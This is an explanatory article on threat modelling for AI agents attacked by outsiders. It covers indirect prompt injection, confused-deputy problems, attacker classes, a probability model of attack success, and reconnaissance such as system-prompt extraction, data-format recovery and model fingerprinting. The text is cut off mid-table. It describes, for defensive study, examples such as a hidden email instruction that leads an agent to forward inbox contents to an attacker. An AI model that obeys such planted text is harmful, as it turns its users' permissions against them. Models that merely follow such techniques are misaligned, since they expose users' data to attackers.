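# Threat modelling for AI agents when the attacker has no privileged access

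## How AI agents take in untrusted content

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside data and act for a user, for example by answering email, browsing the web, editing files or placing orders. Much of what it reads comes from people the user has never met, such as email senders, website owners, and writers of comments and shared documents. The agent handles this material while holding the user's permissions, so an agent that opens a stranger's message may also be able to open the contracts of the user's company and write to its customers.

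This combination is a security problem because a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should act on from text it should only read. An attacker can therefore try to steer an agent by leaving text where the agent will find it, without breaking into anything. Even an outside attacker, meaning someone with no more rights in the target system than any member of the public, can do this by sending an email or publishing a web page. Part of threat modelling for AI agents is working out what such a person could achieve and by what steps.

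### The agent loop

Suppose a company has bought an off-the-shelf assistant for its customer support team. The assistant reads the company's public support inbox, searches its internal documents and can send email. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) would class the first two functions as retrieval tools, which collect information, and the third as an execution tool, which changes something outside the agent. An employee asks the assistant to answer the new warranty questions.

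The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output and puts the results into the next prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) details this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the support assistant, the loop runs as follows.

1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a text. It contains standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the employee's request. All the text that the model receives at one step is its context.
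2. The model generates an output from the context. The output is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it is a request to read the inbox.
3. The harness carries out the call and appends the result to the context. The result is the text of the customers' emails.
4. The harness submits the enlarged context to the model, which produces the next decision, perhaps a search of the internal documents for the warranty terms. The search results go into the context too, and the decision after that may be to send a reply.
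5. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the employee in place of another tool call.

Untrusted text enters at the third step and stays in the context after the model has processed it. In Codex, Bolin notes, the prompt for each request includes the conversation history, and each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. An email the assistant opened earlier is still in the context when the model chooses a recipient for a reply, and when the employee later asks for something unrelated in the same conversation. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Codex replaces the context with a shorter version only when it grows too long, and the untrusted text may or may not remain in that version.

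Because of this loop, the attacker also does not need to know how to operate any of the tools. The model writes the tool calls, so the attacker only needs to influence the text the model bases them on.

### One stream for instructions and data

The items in an agent's context are meant to have different levels of authority. Codex assigns a role to each item of the initial prompt, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, then assistant. Agents commonly have another role for tool output, which the model should treat as information rather than instructions. If models followed these roles strictly, a customer's email could never act as an instruction.

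The roles are themselves marks within the text. Before a model processes a context, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as numbers. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that a model processes all tokens through the same attention mechanism, in which each position in the text draws on other positions, with no built-in distinction between instructions and passive data. The model learns in training to give weight to position, formatting and role marks, but nothing in its architecture enforces this.

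In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written program passes them to the database as if the programmer had written them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent protection because they only predict the next token, without separating instructions from data. In the post's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the system may follow that instruction.

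In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found some evidence that, inside a model, the style of a text can largely override the marker that labels its role. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for different roles, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to text whose style and marker disagreed. In one model, text in the style of a user's message scored 99.7% as user text under the correct marker, and still 87.6% under the marker for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

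Models do not obey every instruction they read. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, an agent summarised a web page containing a plain hidden command to upload a secret file. One model complied in 26% of attempts, and the others in 0 to 2%. The shared stream makes it possible for untrusted content to influence a model, but how often an attack succeeds depends on the model, the wording and many other factors.

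Could better training close the gap altogether? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot, for models of the usual design. Part of their proof concerns the best possible guess about whether a given internal representation came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two sources are equally common, the smallest achievable error is

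P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect judge is wrong 5% of the time. The next part concerns attention. At any position that feeds into a decision about a tool, the model adds up weighted contributions from the rest of the context, and unless every weight on the untrusted text is zero, that text is part of the sum. The last part is that finite training cannot certify correct behaviour over the endless ways of encoding the same content.

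The result is narrow. For single words the overlap is obvious, since "send" has the same initial code in a manager's request and in a stranger's email. For the later representations, in which the model has mixed each word with its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, and the classifier results just described give that assumption some support. They prove that a model's decisions about tools cannot be made independent of how the same content is encoded. Such independence would not be enough to make an agent secure, because a model that obeyed every stranger in every encoding would also have it. The theorem therefore rules out one guarantee that a secure agent would need, but it gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't cover systems in which something other than the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

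*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, originally meant typing something into a chatbot to override its developer's instructions, so the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user influences a model-based system by planting content in outside data that it later reads.

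"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that a model later reads. The tests covered Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as code-completion engines and applications built for the study. In one case, text on a web page that was invisible to the user could steer the Bing assistant reading the same page. The paper distinguishes passive delivery, where the attacker publishes something and waits for a system to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for instance by email. It also observes that the method takes less technical skill than most earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no control over the model or knowledge of it. This is why the threat model needs to include outsiders.

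NIST has since adopted the term and adds that the victim is often the system's own user, because a third party mounts the attack. Planted content can work through instruction injection, where the model treats it as a command, or through data injection, where the model treats it as a trusted fact, such as a sender's name.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a case similar to the support assistant. An agent processes an email from an unknown sender, follows the instructions hidden in it, and collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. According to the brief, the attack depends on the agent being able to read untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally. The support assistant has all three abilities because its job requires them.

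### The confused deputy

In that case, the agent uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who has none, and nobody steals a password. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a computer security term that long predates language models. It describes a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, gave the confused deputy problem its name. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics about its own use, so staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler which file to use for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing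 records were lost.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using at a given moment. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would use its own capability to write statistics and one supplied by the user to write debugging output. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not direct debugging output there.

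The same remedy helps less with agents. The compiler performed a separate operation for each master, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. The support assistant has a single operation for sending email, and its reason for sending any particular message comes from a context that contains both the employee's request and the stranger's text. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web pages, the classical deputy is confused about whom it serves, while the agent is confused about what the person it serves intended. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable", treating this as a risk to limit through design because no fix removes it.

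*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping two maps of such a system, one of who has delegated authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. An inbox appears on both, since the agent has permission to read it and strangers supply its contents. The first map shows nothing wrong with the support assistant, because both the employee and the assistant are allowed to read the inbox and send mail. The problem appears only on the second map, where a line runs from an unknown sender to the tool that sends email.

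*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly, as one in which a logged-in user gets the agent to fetch something the user isn't allowed to see, such as a list of salaries. An outside attacker isn't a logged-in user, so the broader sense applies to the support inbox.

### What a member of the public can and cannot do

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can do and can observe. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends describing each threat by its actor, preconditions, action and consequences. For the support assistant, one entry might read: "A stranger knows the support address and guesses that an assistant processes the mail. The stranger sends a message that the model treats as an instruction, and the assistant emails the stranger an internal document."

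The same guidance defines a trust boundary as a line between parts of a system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Data may need to be checked or blocked at this boundary. The support inbox lies on such a boundary. A mail server may check incoming messages for viruses and forged addresses, but a message that passes can still contain text meant for the model.

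Privileged access is the ability to read or change what the public cannot, such as prompts, memory, code, credentials or model weights (the numbers that training has fixed in the model). Without it, a member of the public can still do the following to the support assistant:

- write to the support inbox, repeatedly if need be;
- read the company's website, with whatever it reveals about products, staff and procedures;
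- buy the same assistant product and experiment with it at home.

The same person cannot:

- edit the assistant's prompt, which holds its standing instructions;
- write directly to its memory;
- add, remove or alter its tools;
- read its logs, and so see which tool calls an email led to.

Studies of attacks more often describe the attacker as black-box or white-box. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of a system, including its training data and architecture, and "black-box" for one with little or no knowledge, who may still be able to query the system and see its answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST considers white-box attacks useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case, because they rest on very strong assumptions. It considers black-box attacks the most practical.

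These labels describe what an attacker knows, which does not determine what privileges they have. Someone who emails the support inbox sees at most the reply, which is less than many black-box studies allow. Yet if the assistant runs on a model with public weights, the same person can download and examine the whole model while having no access to the company's copy, documents or settings. Kim and colleagues therefore classify attackers as external, user-level or internal by their access to the agent during the attack, and consider separately what they needed to prepare it.

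## What an outside attacker has, and what each assumption is worth

Researchers often describe an attacker as having or lacking "access" to an agent, but the word covers four separate assumptions: what the attacker can write, what they know, what they can observe afterwards, and how many tries they get. A stranger who emails a support inbox handled by an AI assistant can write messages but cannot add documents to the company's files. They may know a lot about the assistant or nothing. They see at most a reply, and they can keep writing until someone blocks their address. An experiment can be realistic about some of these assumptions but not others.

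### Four kinds of assumption

Studies usually state what the attacker can write. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), the attacker can post a review or send an email, but cannot tamper with the agent, its standing instructions or the user's request. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of indirect prompt injection, defines the attacker's access more precisely. The attacker may change only outside text that they own or control, such as the note on their own payment, and not the fields that the payment platform fills in.

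Wang and colleagues also distinguish bystanders, whose text the agent happens to come across (such as an unrelated email in the same search results), from participants, whose text the task depends on (such as a bill or a CV). Participants have some legitimate influence over the outcome. For example, a job candidate may describe their own qualifications in a CV, but they have no authority to approve the hire. If the candidate also writes that the personnel department has already approved it, Wang and colleagues count only that false approval as prompt injection.

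*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same test in a benchmark built at Amazon. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a refund dispute gives the refund as $1,074.99, while the platform's order record authorises $899.99. The user has told the agent to go by the order record, so the buyer is trying to settle something outside their authority. Being a participant helps an attacker because the agent has to read their text to do its task. An outsider can often become a participant by placing an order or applying for a job.

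Assumptions about knowledge differ much more. In *TopicAttack* (2025), attackers know nothing about the model, its instructions, its defences or the user's request, only the harmless content into which they insert their own. Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the public structure of the environment and which decisions are likely to lead people to consult the attacker's content, but not the exact task or any internal records. Wang and colleagues let the attacker know the agent, its defence, the model and sometimes the task. They chose a strong attacker to measure robustness reliably, and add that this knowledge gives the attacker no extra write access. *AgentXploit* (2026) allows the most knowledge, giving an authorised evaluator the source code, the configuration and a working copy of the system. The paper states that this setting represents a developer's or auditor's review, not a typical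 external attacker.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, note that an attack matters more when it assumes less knowledge and capability, while a defence matters more when it withstands a stronger attacker. A defence that holds against someone who knows everything about it should also hold against an outsider who lacks that knowledge and uses the same channel, but if it fails, the outsider's chances are still unknown.

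Whether an attacker can learn from a failure depends on what they can observe. Zhang and colleagues' attacker sees neither the agent's reasoning nor its tool calls. Outsiders can sometimes arrange to see more. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), the attacker runs a website and watches the requests that reach it, including which pages the agent opens, in what order and when. They do not know what the user asked the agent to do and cannot see traffic to other sites. They can also insert a link or pop-up into a page the agent visits, which assumes write access that many outsiders would not have. An attacker who emails the support inbox and gets no reply cannot easily tell whether a spam filter stopped the message or the assistant read it and ignored it.

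The number of tries includes both practice beforehand and delivery to the victim. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker can test a set of malicious skills, which are packages of reusable instructions that agents load, offline and receive a report of what happened. They then publish the skills on a marketplace and have no further contact with the victim. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the attacker works directly on the agent under test and uses its responses to guide later attempts. The stranger at the support inbox can practise freely by buying the same assistant product, but each try on the company's own copy risks being noticed.

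### Three classes of adversary

Kim and colleagues assign six attack vectors, or routes into an agent, to their external, user-level and internal adversaries.

| Class | Access during the attack | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| External | Cannot interact with the agent directly, but can change outside resources it may retrieve | Indirect prompt injection; malicious data injection; tool poisoning |
| User-level | Can put content into the agent's input | Direct prompt injection |
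| Internal | Can reach some or all components inside the agent | Model poisoning; memory poisoning |

Here "indirect prompt injection" covers only planted instructions. Planted data has its own entry, with examples ranging from malicious software packages to false payment values. Kim and colleagues regard the external adversary as the most constrained of the three and highly realistic, and the internal adversary as the most severe threat but less practical. How to classify memory poisoning is open to dispute, since *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker with only a regular user's access, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a retrieved web document poisoning memory.

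The external class includes more than one kind of attacker. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's name or description, or putting something malicious in the tool itself. Anyone can publish a tool, but the attack has no effect until a victim adopts the tool. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) therefore treats people who control content and people who publish components as separate attackers. The two differ less when agents choose their own components. OpenClaw, a widely known agent, can search public collections of skills fairly autonomously, so the publisher may not need to persuade a person to install anything.

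Other authors use "external" for someone with a more direct route. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", list five adversaries:

- an unprivileged external attacker, who sends the agent prompts like a normal user or reaches it through public channels;
- a malicious content provider, who controls a page or document the agent may read;
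- a supply-chain attacker, who tampers with components the system depends on;
- an insider or developer;
- someone who has taken over a service that the agent relies on.

Their unprivileged attacker belongs to Kim and colleagues' user-level class when typing prompts, and their content provider belongs to the external class. The "external adversary" in *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), however, submits text directly to the model through public interfaces. Someone who can prompt an agent knows that it will read the message and usually sees the answer. The stranger writing to the support inbox can't count on either. A success rate for an "external attacker" may therefore apply to a company's public chatbot but be of little use for judging an assistant that only employees can instruct.

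Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list typical preconditions for each kind of attack, which include both capabilities of the attacker and faults in the target. Poisoning a document index requires the attacker to be able to change the collection, while abusing a cloud service requires the agent to hold credentials with overly broad permissions. An outsider can't grant the agent those permissions, but may benefit from them without holding the credentials.

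### Privileges in CVSS and the NIST taxonomy

Conventional security has a standard metric for the privileges an attacker must hold before exploiting a software flaw. It is part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades the severity of flaws and is owned and managed by the US non-profit FIRST. CERT/CC's *Privileges Required*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, gives three values for the metric. "High" means significant control over the system, such as an administrator's. "Low" means basic capabilities, typically limited to one ordinary user's settings and resources. "None" means the attacker needs no authorisation.

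A stranger who writes to a support inbox would rate "None" for privileges. An account that anyone can open generally doesn't count as a privilege either, which helps classify borderline cases in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. A buyer in a marketplace dispute needs only such an account. A vendor with a shared workspace inside a company has access that the company granted, which would probably rate "Low". Both write content that an agent later reads, but only the buyer is clearly an outside attacker.

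CVSS is less informative about the other assumptions. FIRST's user guide for version 3.1 tells scorers to assume that the attacker already has advanced knowledge of the target. This keeps scores comparable, but the score cannot show how much an attack depends on inside information. According to the security company Rapid7 (2023), version 4.0 has a separate metric for conditions that must hold before an attack can succeed, with two possible values, "None" and "Present". If an attack works only when an agent opens a planted page, that condition might count as "Present" whether it happens every other day or once in a thousand days. Rapid7 also notes that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

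The NIST taxonomy keeps capability and knowledge apart. For generative AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list four capabilities:

- training data control, the ability to insert or modify training samples;
- query access, the ability to submit queries to a model and receive its output;
- resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in while running;
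- model control, the ability to modify the model's parameters.

Indirect prompt injection uses resource control, which is the ability to change content the model reads. The labels white-box, gray-box and black-box separately describe how much the attacker knows about the model. Query access includes observing the model's responses, and it varies with how much they reveal, such as whether they include token probabilities.

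Some attacker capabilities require no privileged access. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe how an outsider could gain some control over training data by buying web domains that a public training dataset still points to and replacing their content. Neither their list of capabilities nor the CVSS privilege metric covers how many tries the attacker gets.

### The chance that one try does harm

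A simple formula shows what each assumption contributes. It is this reference's own device, not a result from the literature. For one piece of planted content aimed at one agent, let

p = r × c × e,

where

- r is the chance that the agent reads the content, meaning that the content enters its context;
- c is the chance that the agent's behaviour then changes as the attacker intended;
- e is the chance that the change does harm.

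Each factor after the first is conditional on the step before it, so the product is exact for a given message and agent. The factors are hard to estimate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stranger sends one message to the support inbox. The assistant reads one such message in ten, because a filter stops some and staff answer others themselves, so r = 0.1. Of the messages it reads, one in twenty changes what it does, so c = 0.05. In two of every five such cases the change does harm, while in the rest an employee notices or the search turns up nothing confidential, so e = 0.4. Then

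p = 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.002,

or one in 500.

Now suppose a researcher tests the same message on the same assistant, but pastes it straight into the context and counts every change of behaviour as a success. This sets r = e = 1 and gives 0.05, which is 25 times as high. Assuming the message is always read accounts for a factor of 10, and assuming every change of behaviour is harmful accounts for a factor of 2.5. One way to measure what an assumption is worth is to divide the risk with it by the risk without it.

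Many experiments fix one or more factors in this way, often for good reasons. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), the attacker can write retrieved content and tool outputs directly, so r = 1. An attack also counts as successful if the model prints a particular marker, which is harmless by itself. Zhang and colleagues state that their attacker cannot ensure that a run reaches the decision the attacker wants to influence. Each case therefore pairs the attack with a task that does reach it, and the benchmark measures the effect "given that alignment". *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) assumes the agent is already compromised, which amounts to r = c = 1, and examines what the agent can then do to its own stored state.

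Such results are useful because they isolate a single factor, and p can never exceed the smallest of the three. If an agent reads only one planted page in a thousand, p is at most 0.001, even if the model obeys every instruction. But a rate measured with r = 1 may understate the real risk, because the attacks in the experiment may be weaker than those a determined person would write, which would make the measured c too low.

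It is also unsafe to take r from one study and c from another, because the same feature of a message can push the two factors in different directions. For example, a long message full of product details may be more likely to reach the assistant but leave less room for the content meant to influence it. The estimates should be combined only if they describe the same kind of content in the same kind of system.

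### Many agents and many tries

A small p can still produce substantial harm. If 10,000 companies run such an assistant and each receives one message, the expected number of compromises is 10,000 × 0.002 = 20. That average holds even if the cases are not independent, but dependence can change how widely the outcomes vary. If all 10,000 assistants use the same model and the same filter, a given message may have a 1% chance of working on 2,000 of them and a 99% chance of working on none. The expected number is still 20.

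An attacker who cares about one company will repeat the attempt. If n tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.002, the chance of at least one success in 500 tries is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker would need about 350 tries for an even chance, compared with 14 if p were 0.05.

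The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that tries are independent, because repeated tries share a target. Suppose p averages 0.002 because one company in ten has an assistant for which p = 0.02, and the rest have a filter that stops every such message. An attacker who makes 500 tries against one company picked at random then has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, not 63%. Extra tries don't help against the companies with the filter, and they soon become unnecessary against the others. Whenever p varies between targets but stays fixed for each one, applying the formula to the average overstates the chance of at least one success.

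Published tests of Anthropic's Claude models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for two later models, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column below is the independence formula applied to the single-try rate.

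| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured success | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | about 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | about 3% |

The settings differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In each row, repetition helps the attacker, but less than it would if the attempts were independent, and for Opus 4.5 the gap widens as attempts accumulate. Repetition adds little when an attack has almost no chance of working. VentureBeat also reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment.

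A real attacker's tries can depend on each other in other ways. The company may block the sender after a few strange messages, which makes later tries useless. An attacker who sees responses can drop what failed and develop what nearly worked, so later tries are better than earlier ones. The chance of eventual success may then be higher than the formula gives using the first try's p.

Any report of an attack's success should therefore include the number of tries. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation suggests that testing attacks over several attempts may give more realistic results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun prefer multiple trials per case and worst-case reporting, such as counting an attack as successful if any of k runs succeeds. The right k depends on the attacker. In a public competition that NIST helped analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13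 models, or roughly 600 per participant. A stranger would find it hard to send that many odd messages to one support inbox unnoticed.

### How knowledge raises the odds

An attacker who knows the target can better predict what the agent is likely to read, which raises r. If the company's website shows which products carry a warranty, a stranger can send a plausible question about one of them, the kind of message staff hand to the assistant. Knowing the user's task raises r further, because the attacker can choose content that the task is sure to require. Wang and colleagues grant the attacker this knowledge in some settings.

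Knowledge of the target system raises c by helping the attacker fit the content to that system. The attacker in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* knows the format in which the target agent receives data, and can therefore make planted text resemble a field that the agent trusts. The paper argues that attackers can recover this format in practice by several means. Knowing which model or product the target uses also lets an attacker test many versions privately and send the company only the one that worked best.

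Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a better-informed stranger who still has only an email account doubles r to 0.2 and triples c to 0.15, while e stays at 0.4. Then p rises from 0.002 to 0.012. The expected number of compromises among 10,000 agents rises from 20 to 120, and at least one of 500 independent tries would almost certainly succeed.

Whether an attacker who has the agent's source code counts as an outsider depends on how they got it. The evaluator in *AgentXploit* receives the target's source code as part of an authorised review. That is privileged access for a closed commercial product, but anyone can download the code of an open-source agent.

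## What an attacker can learn from outside

An outsider who knows how an agent works can better choose what to write and where to put it. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, calls gathering this knowledge reconnaissance. The attacker may gather it passively or actively, and uses it to plan later stages, for example by tailoring an attack to the model the victim runs.

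The stranger who writes to the support inbox would want to know which model the assistant runs on, which tools it has, what its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contains, how the software lays out the data it passes to the model, and what the employee has asked for. Several of the most accurate methods in the literature for finding these things out depend on information this stranger cannot see.

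### Public documents and code

An attacker can learn most easily from what the company and its suppliers have published. According to MITRE, research papers can reveal the model architecture an organisation builds on, and technical blogs often contain more practical details, such as the frameworks it uses. Attackers can also look up known weaknesses of a type of model, sometimes with working code. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* covers the document collections that an assistant searches before it answers. An attacker may find these named in public documentation, or talk to the assistant and notice which sources it refers to. This is especially useful to an attacker who can only plant content, because it shows where the assistant might read it.

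Reading public material takes almost no resources and rarely alerts the target, although MITRE notes that a company hosting its own files may see who has downloaded them. The material varies in reliability. The source code of an open-source agent describes that version exactly, while a blog post may describe a system the company has since replaced. Neither shows how a particular customer has configured the product.

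An outsider may not know whether an agent reads a given inbox. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial mirror of ATLAS, describes a simple test under "Active Scanning" in which the attacker emails an organisation's service addresses and checks the replies for signs that an AI agent wrote them. This takes one message per address, but the lack of a reply doesn't show whether an agent reads the inbox. Some agents are easier to find. The *Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002)* part of OpenClaw's own threat model lists attackers who scan the internet for exposed OpenClaw gateways.

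### Recovering the data format

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* assumes that the attacker knows the agent's data format. According to the paper, the method for recovering that format depends on where the software builds it.

Some formats take shape on the user's own machine. An attacker who installs the agent can then look at the data it displays, read its source code if that is public, or reverse-engineer the program and intercept its traffic. The authors expect this to work with high confidence, since everything happens on a computer that the attacker controls. Other formats take shape on a remote server. There the attacker has to get the model to reveal the format through a jailbreak, a conversation designed to get round the model's training, and this may fail. The authors recovered 13 formats from real products:

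| Method | Formats recovered | Where the software builds them |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at what the agent displays | Comments in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI; Slack messages in Claude Code | User's machine |
| Reading source code | Page elements in Nanobrowser | User's machine |
| Reverse engineering | Page elements in Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and ChatGPT Atlas | User's machine |
| Jailbreaking the model | Tool calls in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI; emails in ChatGPT and Claude | Remote server |

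None of these methods requires any access to the victim's installation. Eight of the 13 formats did not even require the model's cooperation.

An attacker forging data in JSON, a common text format for structured data, gains a good deal from knowing how a record is put together but little from getting every character right. Across six models, a complete fake JSON record succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20% for loose fake fields. In tests with GPT-5.2 that varied the punctuation separating fields, the success rate for JSON stayed between 35.8% and 43.3% whichever marks were used. Exact punctuation mattered more for web-page data, where the success rate was 100% with the real marks and between 20% and 53.3% with substitutes.

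### Asking for the system prompt

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested how much of a system prompt an attacker can obtain through ordinary chat. The attacker is itself an AI agent, which sends text to the target and reads the replies, and knows nothing about the prompt, the model or its defences. It has 14 techniques that take a single message and 14 that take several, all written in advance by the researchers. It learns which ones to use on a given target by scoring each technique s as

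UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c√(ln N / nₛ),

where r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ the number of times the agent has tried it, N the total number of attempts, and c a constant, here √2. The first term favours techniques that have worked, and the second favours those the agent has seldom tried. Each model got a budget of 20 attempts.

An attacker has no original to compare the answers with, so the system compares them with one another. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the answers are when it repeats a technique and when it switches to another. An average similarity of at least 0.7 counts as success. By this standard, the attack succeeded on all 41 commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tried in January 2026. A single request was enough for 33 of them, and the other eight took longer conversations.

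The 100% figure should be read with care because only one model, Grok, gave the actual text of its prompt. Of the models tested, 29% gave a detailed account of specific rules, and 68% gave little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines. The researchers also accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and a model accessed this way may have had little hidden text to reveal.

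Consistent answers can also be false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer when describing themselves, and six of these never gave the right one in repeated attempts with different techniques. An attacker who checked only for consistency could easily have believed them. Where the true prompt was known, however, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and accuracy over the course of a conversation, so consistency is a reasonable guide on average.

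The strongest evidence comes from targets whose prompts are public. For Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, two open-source coding tools, text extracted within 15 attempts had similarity scores of 0.872 and 0.671, respectively, when compared with the prompts in the source code. The scores reflect shared meaning rather than the percentage of text recovered, so a high score does not show that any particular sentence is right. In another test, on Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt the researchers had supplied, a plain request scored 0.80 and the full method scored 0.889 with ten attempts.

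Across four models, telling the model not to reveal its prompt lowered the average similarity only slightly, from 0.719 to 0.676. Describing the extraction techniques in detail and advising the model how to respond lowered it to 0.587. A developer should probably assume that outsiders can learn the gist of a system prompt, including its exceptions and its rules about tools, and should not store secrets in it.

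All of this depends on the attacker being able to converse with the agent. A company's public chatbot allows that, but its support inbox hardly does, because staff may notice the odd questions and the attacker may get no reply. The attacker could instead buy a copy of the agent and question it privately, which would reveal the vendor's instructions but not anything the company has added to them.

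### Identifying the model

An attacker who knows which model an agent uses can choose published attacks that work on it. A model may be wrong about its own developer, so researchers identify it from its behaviour, which they call fingerprinting. LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025), an influential early method, sends eight fixed queries to an application and passes the answers to a trained classifier. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) reports its accuracy as over 95% across 42 model versions.

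Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, give two reasons why fixed queries work less well on real services. Some of LLMmap's queries resemble attacks, so a safety filter may block them. LLMmap also assumes that a model answers a query in much the same way whatever its configuration, but a long system prompt can change the answer a great deal. Their method first generates harmless questions about the service's subject, such as asking a shopping assistant to compare products. It then bases further tests on the service's answers and looks for the candidate model whose responses match best. A small experiment with four open models supports this approach, because each model generally assigned a higher probability to text it had written than the other models did.

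Ordinary conversation may be enough for an attacker to learn about an agent. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had one model chat with others about topics such as customer support, and trained a classifier on stylistic features and short sequences of words or characters. Nothing in the conversation looks like a probe, so a person watching would have no reason to be suspicious.

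An agent's actions, as well as its text, can help an attacker identify the model behind it. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) asked agents to copy awkward strings into a tool call. Models split text into tokens differently, and some produced malformed calls that the tool rejected. The sequence of repairs that followed revealed more than the first error. Two Llama models that split text in the same way were indistinguishable by their first errors, but including the repairs distinguished them 93% of the time. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents small tasks with a planted difficulty, such as a test that contradicts the specification, and recorded how each agent dealt with it.

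| Study | What the tester must see | Candidate models | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Answers to eight chosen queries | 42 | Over 95% |
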